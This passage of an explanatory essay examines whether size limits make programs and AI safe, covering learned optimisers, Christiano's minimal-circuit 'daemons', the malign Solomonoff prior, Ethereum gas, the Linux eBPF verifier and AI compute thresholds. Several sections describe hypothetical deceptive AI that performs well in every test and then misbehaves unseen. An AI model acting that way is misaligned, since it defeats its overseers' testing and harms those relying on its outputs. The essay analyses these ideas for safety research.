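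The optimiser might also produce a program that follows one wall of the maze. This program is even shorter and gets through many mazes without planning. Compression favours general methods, only some of which are searches.

Variety in the tasks favours search for a separate reason. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of selecting a good policy in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose that training can do P bits of this work in total, and that the tasks come in N kinds, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training could spend f(x) bits on building a search routine that does x bits of work whenever it runs, and divide the rest among the N kinds. Each kind then gets

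**(P − f(x)) / N + x**

Suppose an optimiser has 1,000 bits to divide equally among the kinds of task it must handle, and can use 200 of them to build a routine that does 10 bits of work on each task. With 10 kinds of task, each gets 100 bits without the routine and 90 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without it and 18 with it. The routine is worth building when there are more than 20 kinds, which is 200 divided by 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why they expect search in systems that deal with the real world, where most situations are new.

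They also give several reasons why training might *not* produce a search:

- **Running time.** A penalty on slow answers favours good rules of thumb that training has worked out in advance. In 2019 developers typically spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which also favoured doing the work in advance.
- **Reachability.** Training proceeds by small improvements, and half a search routine may be no improvement at all, in which case training may never arrive at a whole one.
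- **Narrow tasks.** If every situation is much like the last, a fixed rule is enough.

Capping a network's size has two opposing effects on whether training produces a search routine. A smaller network has less room for memorised answers, which favours compressed policies. But it can also represent fewer algorithms, so a search routine is less likely to be among those that training can reach. Hubinger and colleagues mention both effects but don't say which is stronger.

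A learned optimiser can score well in training while pursuing the wrong goal. In another of their examples, a system learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, a system with the second goal would navigate skilfully to the chairs. If recognising red takes fewer bits than recognising a door, a tight size limit makes the wrong goal more likely. Drexler's plan to distil an AI system down to the shortest one that can still learn would deliberately impose such a limit.

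### Limiting computation as well as length

Unlike a program's length, a *circuit*'s size includes every repeated step. A circuit consists of gates, each of which combines one or two bits into a new bit. Signals pass through it once, without loops, so a calculation that repeats a step a million times needs a million copies of that step's gates unless someone finds a shortcut. Limiting the number of gates therefore limits the amount of computation as well as the length of the description.

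Counting gates instead of bytes reverses which of the two noughts-and-crosses players is smaller. A circuit that recognises each of the 5,478 positions and gives the stored reply needs roughly 100,000 gates. A circuit that spells out the full search needs more than 12 million just to check for completed lines. A limit on gates could therefore allow the table and exclude the search.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be what he called a *daemon*, a process that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own aims. For instance, a search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past might find one that predicts well in order to be chosen. Once chosen, it may have reason to predict badly.

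Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit is safe, because a daemon has to use some of its gates to decide whether to predict well. During training it always decides to, so the part of the daemon that does the predicting would perform just as well alone. That part is a smaller circuit, and it has no way of deciding to predict badly later.

He couldn't turn this into a proof. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and the useful part of a circuit may be too entangled with the rest to separate. In the extreme case, cryptography could scramble the daemon so that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller circuit from it, even though one exists.

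In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai raised the example of evolution. Evolution selects for having descendants, but people mostly pursue things that used to lead to descendants, such as tasty food and friendship. A minimal circuit that had to do as well as a human would probably aim at such things directly, because working out every action from the ultimate goal takes more computation. It would then keep pursuing them in conditions where they no longer lead to descendants. Christiano agreed, and separated two cases:

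- An *upstream* daemon aims at something that leads to the result we want, as food leads to descendants.
- A *downstream* daemon aims at something that the result leads to, such as its own survival, and produces the result as a means to that.

His argument applies only to downstream daemons. He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to deal with, because testing in a wider range of situations should expose them. A downstream daemon has a reason to behave well in every test and wait until it can misbehave without anyone noticing in time.

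Other counterexamples use problems that already contain an agent. To predict an opponent's moves in a game, a circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, including any plan to play differently once the practice games are over. Christiano would exclude such problems because the agent comes from the task rather than from the search for a small circuit.

Hubinger later constructed a counterexample that is harder to exclude. It uses tasks such as "here are some labelled pictures, now label this new one", and runs as follows:

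1. Suppose that the smallest circuit for a large set of these tasks is one that learns. It takes the examples, searches for a model that fits them, and runs that model.
2. Suppose that for at least one task in the set, the model it finds is deceptive, meaning that it does well on the examples and then misbehaves.
3. Combine all the tasks into one big task that begins by drawing one of them at random. A circuit achieves a given average score on the big task exactly when it achieves that average over the set, so the smallest circuit is the same as before.
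4. The smallest circuit for the big task therefore sometimes runs a deceptive model.

A minimal circuit wastes no gates, but it stays small by finding a model quickly, and that model needn't be the smallest or fastest one. The safety argument for minimal circuits therefore doesn't apply to the models they find.

Critics doubted the first of the proof's two suppositions, because a circuit with good rules already built in might need fewer gates than one that learns them each time. Hubinger answered that building in rules takes more gates with every additional task, while a learning procedure needs the same number for each. The second supposition, that learning sometimes yields a deceptive model, is much of what the original question was about. Christiano found the argument reasonably convincing, but didn't think it ruled out penalties on computation as a safety measure. He suggested that if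 the people judging a system's predictions understood why a safe search is better, they would trust predictions from a safe inner search more, and training would favour systems that use one.

Limiting the number of gates removes one reason to expect hidden searches but does not rule them out. It also has little to do with limiting file size. Christiano said the question had little practical importance, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simple descriptions.

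### A few bytes that simulate a world

The most extreme argument about short programs concerns Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction. It considers every program that prints a sequence of symbols and gives each program p a weight of 2^−l(p), the same share that universal search gives it. As data arrive, it discards the programs that got them wrong and adds up the weights of the rest to find how likely each next symbol is. These weights are called the *Solomonoff prior*, where a prior is a set of probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence. No computer can calculate them exactly, because of Turing's result on halting.

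Christiano argued in 2016 that programs containing agents with their own aims would control many of these predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu (2020), sets the argument out with an example. Suppose we want to predict what a certain person will type. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and reads off the typing. The second may well be shorter, because the universe may have started out simpler than a furnished room, and the method charges nothing for running time. A third kind of program simulates a different universe:

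1. Its laws and starting state are simple, so the program is short.
2. It runs for long enough that intelligent beings evolve.
3. Some of them work out that their world may be one of the programs in somebody's predictor, and which parts of their world the predictor might read as output.
4. They use those parts to send correct predictions, so that their program keeps its weight. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they send whatever serves their aims.

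A program that predicts honestly for a while and then switches would normally have to be longer than one that is always honest. Here the plan to switch adds nothing to the program's length, because the beings think of it themselves.

Xu estimates how long such a program would be using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes, or 96 in a less convenient language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life and that 2 could say which cell to read, which brings the total to 16. The 8 bytes are pure speculation, since nobody has seen intelligent life develop in the Game of Life. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the whole program. Xu reckons that any program that fits the observations behind an important decision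 would be at least a megabyte long, so a simulated world would take up only a tiny part of it.

The beings would also have an advantage over an honest program, because they could ignore every world where success would gain them nothing. Xu estimates that concentrating on predictors in which their own world has a short description gives them an advantage of a factor of a million to a billion, and that concentrating on important decisions adds another factor of a thousand. Together, these factors make up for 30 to 40 bits of extra length. The argument therefore works if describing the beings' world and where to read it takes at most about 40 bits more than describing our own world and where to read that, but nobody knows whether it does.

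Much of the debate is about where to read the output. The beings may not be able to control the cells that are simplest to specify, such as those at the start of their universe. Xu replies that the honest program has the same problem, because it has to pick out one keyboard on one planet at one time. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen and Christiano argue about whether the beings could know which parts of their world the program reads. Cohen says nothing inside a simulated world gives evidence about how the program turns that world into output. If the program has 80 output instructions with three options each, the beings face 3⁸⁰ possibilities and have no reason to prefer any of them. Christiano agrees that they can't find out, but says they don't need to, because they could send the same message in many ways at once, for example with star-sized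 clumps of matter or the most energetic events in their universe. Very few output rules would pick up any of these, but he thinks far fewer would read one particular camera on Earth.

Running time raises a different difficulty. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that nobody inside a program can simulate a person who uses the true Solomonoff prior, because no program can calculate it. The beings could only study people who use some practical approximation. Anyone who designs such an approximation will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates whole galaxies before making its first prediction is extremely slow. The beings could therefore influence only the ideal prior, and they couldn't predict how anyone uses it.

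Commenters answered that rough knowledge is often enough for manipulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist was not persuaded that results about the ideal method apply to modified versions of it, since a small change to an idealised system can sometimes alter its behaviour completely.

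How much a time penalty helps depends on its form. The *speed prior*, a common proposal, in effect adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a simulation of 10⁶⁰ steps would add only about 200 bits, or 25 bytes. A fixed cap on the number of steps would exclude that simulation, and every real computer has such a cap.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's essay, argues that the root of the problem is that Solomonoff's method treats the predictor as something outside the world that merely receives data, not that programs can run for a long time. A program that correctly describes our universe still needs extra bits to specify that the data come from this particular sensor and not from the inside of a star. Beings who simulate our universe to influence decisions would concentrate on places where somebody is making decisions, so their programs need fewer bits for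 that part of the description. Kosoy thinks any powerful system that favours simple explanations and treats itself as separate from the world could reach the same conclusion by reasoning about such beings, without simulating them in full.

In 2025 this point about *embeddedness* (a predictor is part of the world it predicts) partly persuaded a researcher who had long rejected the argument. The researcher still thought the argument required too many things to be true at once. For example, the simulated beings would have to care about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. Their hypothesis would also lose some weight each time they could have interfered and didn't. The researcher guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

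A correct program of n bits provides some protection, because the prediction errors Solomonoff's method will ever make then total at most about n bits. But this doesn't limit when the errors happen, and the beings in the argument would save theirs for the decisions that matter most.

### What experiments have shown

Researchers can't test the Solomonoff prior, but they can test whether neural networks behave as if they favoured short descriptions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each picture contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark at the right-hand edge. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermarks could be very informative, but only to a network that had memorised a whole collection of patterns.

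Their theory is that a network picks whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the training data:

**total length = length of the rule + number of examples × bits needed per example to correct its errors**

Suppose the colour rule takes 1,000 bits plus half a bit per example, and the shape rule takes 6,000 bits plus a tenth of a bit per example. Colour gives the shorter total up to 12,500 examples, and shape does after that. With still more data, a long rule that uses the watermarks can give a shorter total than shape.

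Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule from how much error a network accumulated while learning it, so a "short" rule is one that networks learn from few examples. They then trained new networks on data sets of different sizes. To find out which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time among the test pictures and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to watermarks in another, at close to the predicted points. Across all the variations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The main difference from the theory was that the networks switched gradually rather than suddenly.

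The colour rule is the same kind of mistake as heading for anything red in the maze example, and the experiment shows that more data can correct it. A strict size limit could prevent that correction. With the illustrative numbers, a 5,000-bit limit would exclude the shape rule however many examples there were, leaving the learner with the colour rule. The same limit could also help by excluding the long watermark rule, which fails as soon as the watermarks change. Whether a limit helps depends on whether the rule we want is shorter or longer than the wrong rules the learner might adopt, and developers usually don't know that.

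These networks sorted pictures, and nothing suggests that they searched for anything or had goals. There is much less evidence for learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical arguments rather than examples, and said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimisers. They also warned that a learned optimiser would be hard to recognise, partly because "optimiser" has no precise general definition. Researchers have since found signs that some networks trained to play games look several moves ahead, although nobody built a search into them. This is some evidence that networks can learn to search, but it doesn't show that lack of space caused them to, or that they had aims their developers didn't intend. The arguments about minimal circuits and simulated worlds remain entirely theoretical.

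It is also unclear how much these arguments apply to a legal limit on size. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how training selects for it. Hubinger usually means the length of the code needed to write an algorithm, while Marty and colleagues measure how quickly a network learns a rule. A regulator would count bytes or parameters, and training normally doesn't change a network's number of parameters, whichever rule it learns.

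## What can be limited instead of size, and do existing rules do it?

Instead of limiting a program's size, people can limit what it uses while it runs, such as time, memory and access to other systems. The Ethereum network and the Linux operating system, which both run code from strangers, depend mainly on limits of this kind. Their size limits reduce the work of checking and loading code. AI laws in the European Union and California give some developers extra duties based on how much computation went into training a model, but they don't forbid any model on that basis.

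### Why a limit on steps works

In one step, a Turing machine can change at most one square of its tape and move at most one square. If someone stops it after T steps, it has written at most T symbols and has never been more than T squares from its starting point. This argument doesn't depend on the machine's table, so it holds for programs of every length. The six-state champion could run for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, but if someone stops it after a million steps, it has written at most a million symbols.

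A limit on steps doesn't control how useful each step is, so a program can use stored knowledge to get round it, much as a program can get round a size limit by running longer. The key-testing program makes 1.1 billion tries a second, enough to test every 30-bit key in that time. If the owner always uses a birthday, a program with that fact built in has only about 36,500 dates in a century to try. At the same speed, it would finish well within a limit of a thousandth of a second.

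A limit on memory also limits running time, though much more loosely. Suppose a six-state machine has only 20 squares of tape. Its situation at any moment is its state, its position and the contents of the tape, so there are 6 × 20 × 2²⁰, or about 126 million, possible situations. A machine that takes more steps than that has repeated a situation and will loop forever. A laptop could find out in about an eighth of a second whether any such machine halts, although nobody can yet do this for every six-state machine with unlimited tape. With 100 squares, the same check could take 24 quadrillion years, so a memory limit usually needs a time limit as well.

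Limits on access can work in the same way. If every computer had let its programs contact only ten new addresses a second, the number of computers infected by Slammer would have doubled every 66 minutes instead of every 8.5 seconds, according to the formula for the worm's spread. Infecting 75,000 computers would have taken about 18 hours, whatever the worm's length.

All of these limits need something outside the program to count what it uses and stop it. Slammer's victims had nothing of the kind.

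### How Ethereum charges for every step

Ethereum is a network of thousands of computers that keep a shared record of payments. Anyone can store a program there, called a *smart contract*, and all the computers run it to check that they agree on the result. A program that never stopped could therefore tie up the whole network. Such a program can be just three bytes long. The byte 5b marks a place in the code, and 5f and 56 jump back to it.

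Ethereum deals with this by charging for each operation in units called *gas*. Whoever starts a program sets the maximum amount of gas it can use. If the program reaches that limit, the computers stop it, undo its changes and still charge the fee. Every program therefore stops eventually, so nobody has to solve the halting problem. *Ethereum's highly anticipated Fusaka upgrade went live on December 3, 2025* describes an added cap of 16,777,216 gas per transaction. Each round of the three-byte loop uses 11 gas, so the loop can repeat about 1.5 million times in one transaction.

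Ethereum also limits each contract to 24,576 bytes. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) explains in *EIP-170* that the limit was needed because calling a contract cost a fixed amount of gas, whatever the contract's length. Every computer had to read the whole contract from disk and prepare it to run, which took longer for longer contracts, so someone could have made the network do a lot of work for a small fee. The size limit caps this loading work but has no effect on how long the contract runs afterwards.

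Some proposals would therefore charge for length. *ECIP 1083* (Ethereum Classic Improvement Proposals), written for a network that split off from Ethereum, argues that the fixed charge was the only reason for the limit, and would replace the limit with a variable charge. *EIP-7907* (Cooper, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) would keep a limit, set at 64 kilobytes, and add a charge of 2 gas for every 32 bytes beyond the first 24 kilobytes. Loading a 64-kilobyte contract would then cost an extra 2,560 gas, less than 0.02 per cent of what one transaction may use.

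The size limit has also caused problems. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-5027* describes how developers split a large contract into several smaller ones that work together. Another proposal attributes bugs and lost money to such workarounds. Rebuffo and Adams (2025) propose in *EIP-7954* to raise the limit to 65,536 bytes, and expect at most a marginal increase in the risk of attacks that overload the network. This change is on the list of proposals for Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam. Developers had not set a date for the upgrade on the main network by late November, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

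Gas protects the network only if the price of each operation reflects the work it causes. The built-in function MODEXP does arithmetic with very large numbers. It used to accept numbers of almost any length and often charged too little, so a single transaction could take up most of the time available for processing a *block*, the batch of transactions the network handles together. The Fusaka upgrade raised the minimum charge from 200 to 500 gas and limited each number to 1,024 bytes. A length limit helps here because MODEXP always does the same kind of calculation, and the length of the numbers determines how much work it does.

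Even correct prices protect only the computers. A contract with a bug can give away its owner's money while using very little gas.

### How Linux checks programs before running them

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's memory and hardware. Linux has a system called eBPF that lets people load small programs into its kernel, for example to filter network traffic. These programs run with the kernel's privileges, so a faulty one could crash the computer or leak passwords.

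Before running an eBPF program, Linux passes it to a *verifier*. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first looks for forbidden loops and unreachable instructions. It then simulates every path through the program and tracks the values that each variable could have. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the example of a variable between 10 and 30. If the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier follows one path with values from 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. If any path could read memory outside the permitted area, the verifier rejects the program.

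The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* lists further limits. A program gets 512 bytes of stack, a kind of working memory, and can call only the kernel functions that Linux makes available to programs of its type. Programs from users without special privileges can have at most 4,096 instructions. For other programs, the verifier stops after exploring a million instructions.

The length limit exists mainly to keep verification feasible. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the verifier has to examine every path, so it can finish in time only if programs are fairly small and simple.

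Originally the length limit also restricted running time, because the verifier rejected all loops. Without loops, a program can carry out each instruction at most once, so 4,096 instructions meant at most 4,096 steps, apart from any work done by the kernel functions it called. To repeat something, programmers had to write it out again each time. Since version 5.3, Linux has allowed loops that the verifier can confirm will end. The limit now mostly applies to simulated steps instead of length, because the verifier counts every repetition. A loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times uses at least 2,000 of the million steps allowed.

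Programmers get round this count too, often by splitting a program into several that hand over to one another, because Linux verifies each one separately, according to eBPF Docs. They can also call a kernel function that repeats part of the program. In *When BPF programs need to die*, Sahu and Williams show a program of a few lines that runs a loop 1,000 times, printing a message 100,000 times on each pass. The verifier accepts it, and it runs for about two minutes. Jia and colleagues ran a similar program for 800 seconds and calculated that a more elaborate version would run for millions of years. The verifier had guaranteed only that both programs would eventually halt.

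Sahu and Williams therefore want a way to stop programs while they run. Stopping a program is harder in a kernel than on Ethereum, because Linux can't simply undo what the program has done. If Linux kills a program that has locked some data, everything else that needs the data may wait forever. Sahu and Williams propose altering the running program so that it skips its remaining calls to the kernel, except those that release whatever it is holding.

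The limits on access have had gaps as well. Jia and colleagues crashed the kernel with an approved program that called a buggy permitted function. That function can directly or indirectly call more than 4,800 others, and the verifier checks none of them. Of 40 security-related bugs they counted in 2021 and 2022, 22 were in the verifier and 18 in the functions that programs may call. Because of such problems, the kernel's developers have been reluctant to let ordinary users load eBPF programs.

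### Languages in which every program halts

Another approach is to use a language that can't express an endless loop. Bitcoin's scripting language has no loops, and the proof assistant Coq accepts a program only if it can verify that the program will halt.

Such a language can't express every program that halts. In particular, it can't express an interpreter for itself. Suppose it could express an interpreter I(p, x) that returns the result of any program p on any input x. Then a program that takes p as input, calculates I(p, p) and adds 1 would also be in the language. Given its own text as input, this program would have to return one more than its own result, which is impossible.

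This rules out a universal machine in the full sense, but the practical loss is small. An interpreter that runs any program for up to 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then stops always halts, so a language of this kind can allow it. No real computer could reach that limit. Programmers lose some convenience because they must give every search a maximum length or prove that it ends.

The protection is also small, because "always halts" can mean after an unimaginably long time. This 89-byte Python program uses only loops whose number of repetitions Python fixes when each loop starts, so it is certain to halt:

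```
x=2
for a in range(x):
 for b in range(x):
  for c in range(x):
   for d in range(x):x+=1
```

With only the innermost loop, x would reach 4. With two loops it would reach 8, and with three, 2,048. With all four, adding 1 at a time makes x larger than a tower of 2,048 twos.

Removing loops altogether doesn't solve the problem if programs can call one another. Suppose contract 0 calls contract 1 twice, contract 1 calls contract 2 twice, and so on up to contract 50, which does one step of work. All 51 contracts are tiny and contain no loops, but together they do more than a quadrillion steps. Ethereum would need something like gas to prevent this even in a language where every program halts.

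### What AI laws count

The EU AI Act mentions parameter count but doesn't cap it. Its *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters* says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained in the usual way on a large amount of data, should count as general. A recital explains a law and creates no duties by itself. *Annex XIII* lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether a model poses "systemic risk". The list begins with the number of parameters, then the amount of data and the computation used for training, but gives no figure for any of them.

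Where the rules do give figures, they mostly count training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses this measure:

| Training compute above | Where | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines | Commission will probably treat the model as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. Developer must document it, follow copyright law and summarise the training data. |
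| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Law presumes systemic risk. Developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework. |

All three thresholds trigger duties, but none prohibits a developer from training or selling a larger model. SB 53 also bases some duties on the developer's revenue, which is not a property of the model.

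The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the Commission chose training compute. It thought it impractical to list the abilities that make a model general, because general-purpose models can do so many things. Training compute, which the guidelines call an "imperfect proxy", combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily.

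A common estimate shows how it combines them:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data**

The 6 is three times the figure for running a model, because in training the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. By this formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission based its figure on eight models that had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

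The threshold depended on which models the European Commission used as examples. The draft threshold was 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the smaller models it had looked at were research projects and not typical of what the law should cover.

A larger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one. DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses only 37 billion of those parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model with 100 billion parameters that used all of them for each token would cross that threshold after 17 trillion tokens.

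### Where the alternatives fail

Training compute includes the computation used to produce a model, but not the computation used to run it afterwards. If a developer lets a finished model write 100 times as much reasoning before it answers, each answer takes at least 100 times as much computation, but the training compute stays the same.

Rules based on training compute can also miss small changes to a model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Post-training can bring out abilities with far less compute. Morris and colleagues did this by training only 13 numbers.

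Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, is another way to get more ability from less training. Under the EU rules, a distilled model's total includes the compute that went into the original, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But a company that distils a rival's model through its public service may not know that figure and has little reason to disclose the distillation. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model, but its definition doesn't mention distillation.

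Better training methods weaken a compute threshold over time, just as rising capability per parameter weakens a cap on parameters. If the compute needed to train a model with some ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would take an eighth of that in 2028. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, according to the law firm Freshfields, but it would have to keep lowering it.

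A limit on running time fails if it applies separately to each copy of a program. If nobody may run the key-testing program for more than an hour, 8,766 copies on different computers can still do a year's work in that hour. One participant raised the same objection in *EIP-7825*, a discussion of Ethereum's cap on gas per transaction, asking why an attacker couldn't send many transactions. Another replied that the cap only had to stop one transaction from occupying a processor for a long time. Ethereum limits the total separately, by default to 60 million gas per block, which leaves room for only three transactions of the maximum size. AI regulators have no equivalent limit, since nobody adds up what every copy of a model does in all the world's data centres.

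Limits on access can fail if the software that enforces them is flawed, as the Linux bugs show. They also tend to loosen as people ask for more useful programs. Jia and colleagues found that every two years, developers were adding about 50 functions that eBPF programs could call. An AI agent that can't use the internet or change files is safer than one that can, but its owner will often want it to do both.

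Testing a model's capabilities comes closest to measuring what matters, but a poor result may only show that the testers used the wrong method. Testing Vergara-Browne and colleagues' pre-trained model on mathematics without the 545-byte program would have badly underestimated it, and nobody knows whether a better program would raise its score further.

### Using a rough measure to decide whom to examine

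A threshold can be useful without measuring danger. Health services often invite people for cancer screening when they reach a certain age. Age doesn't show who has cancer, but it is easy to check and helps doctors decide whom to examine. Training compute can likewise help regulators decide which models to examine. Developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet, and most of the systems that regulators worry about need a lot of it.

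Mistakes also do less harm when a threshold only triggers an examination. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer does some unnecessary tests and paperwork. A ban at the same threshold would keep that model off the market.

The European Commission's guidelines allow exceptions to their compute thresholds in both directions. A model that only turns speech into text isn't general-purpose, even if training it took 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

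These corrections work only if someone notices the model. A developer below the threshold may have no duty to report anything, so the Commission would have to find out some other way, perhaps after many people were already using the model. The guidelines also leave a gap by excluding narrow models, such as those that only play chess or only predict the weather. By the same reasoning, they would exclude a model that could only find ways into computer networks, however good it was at that.
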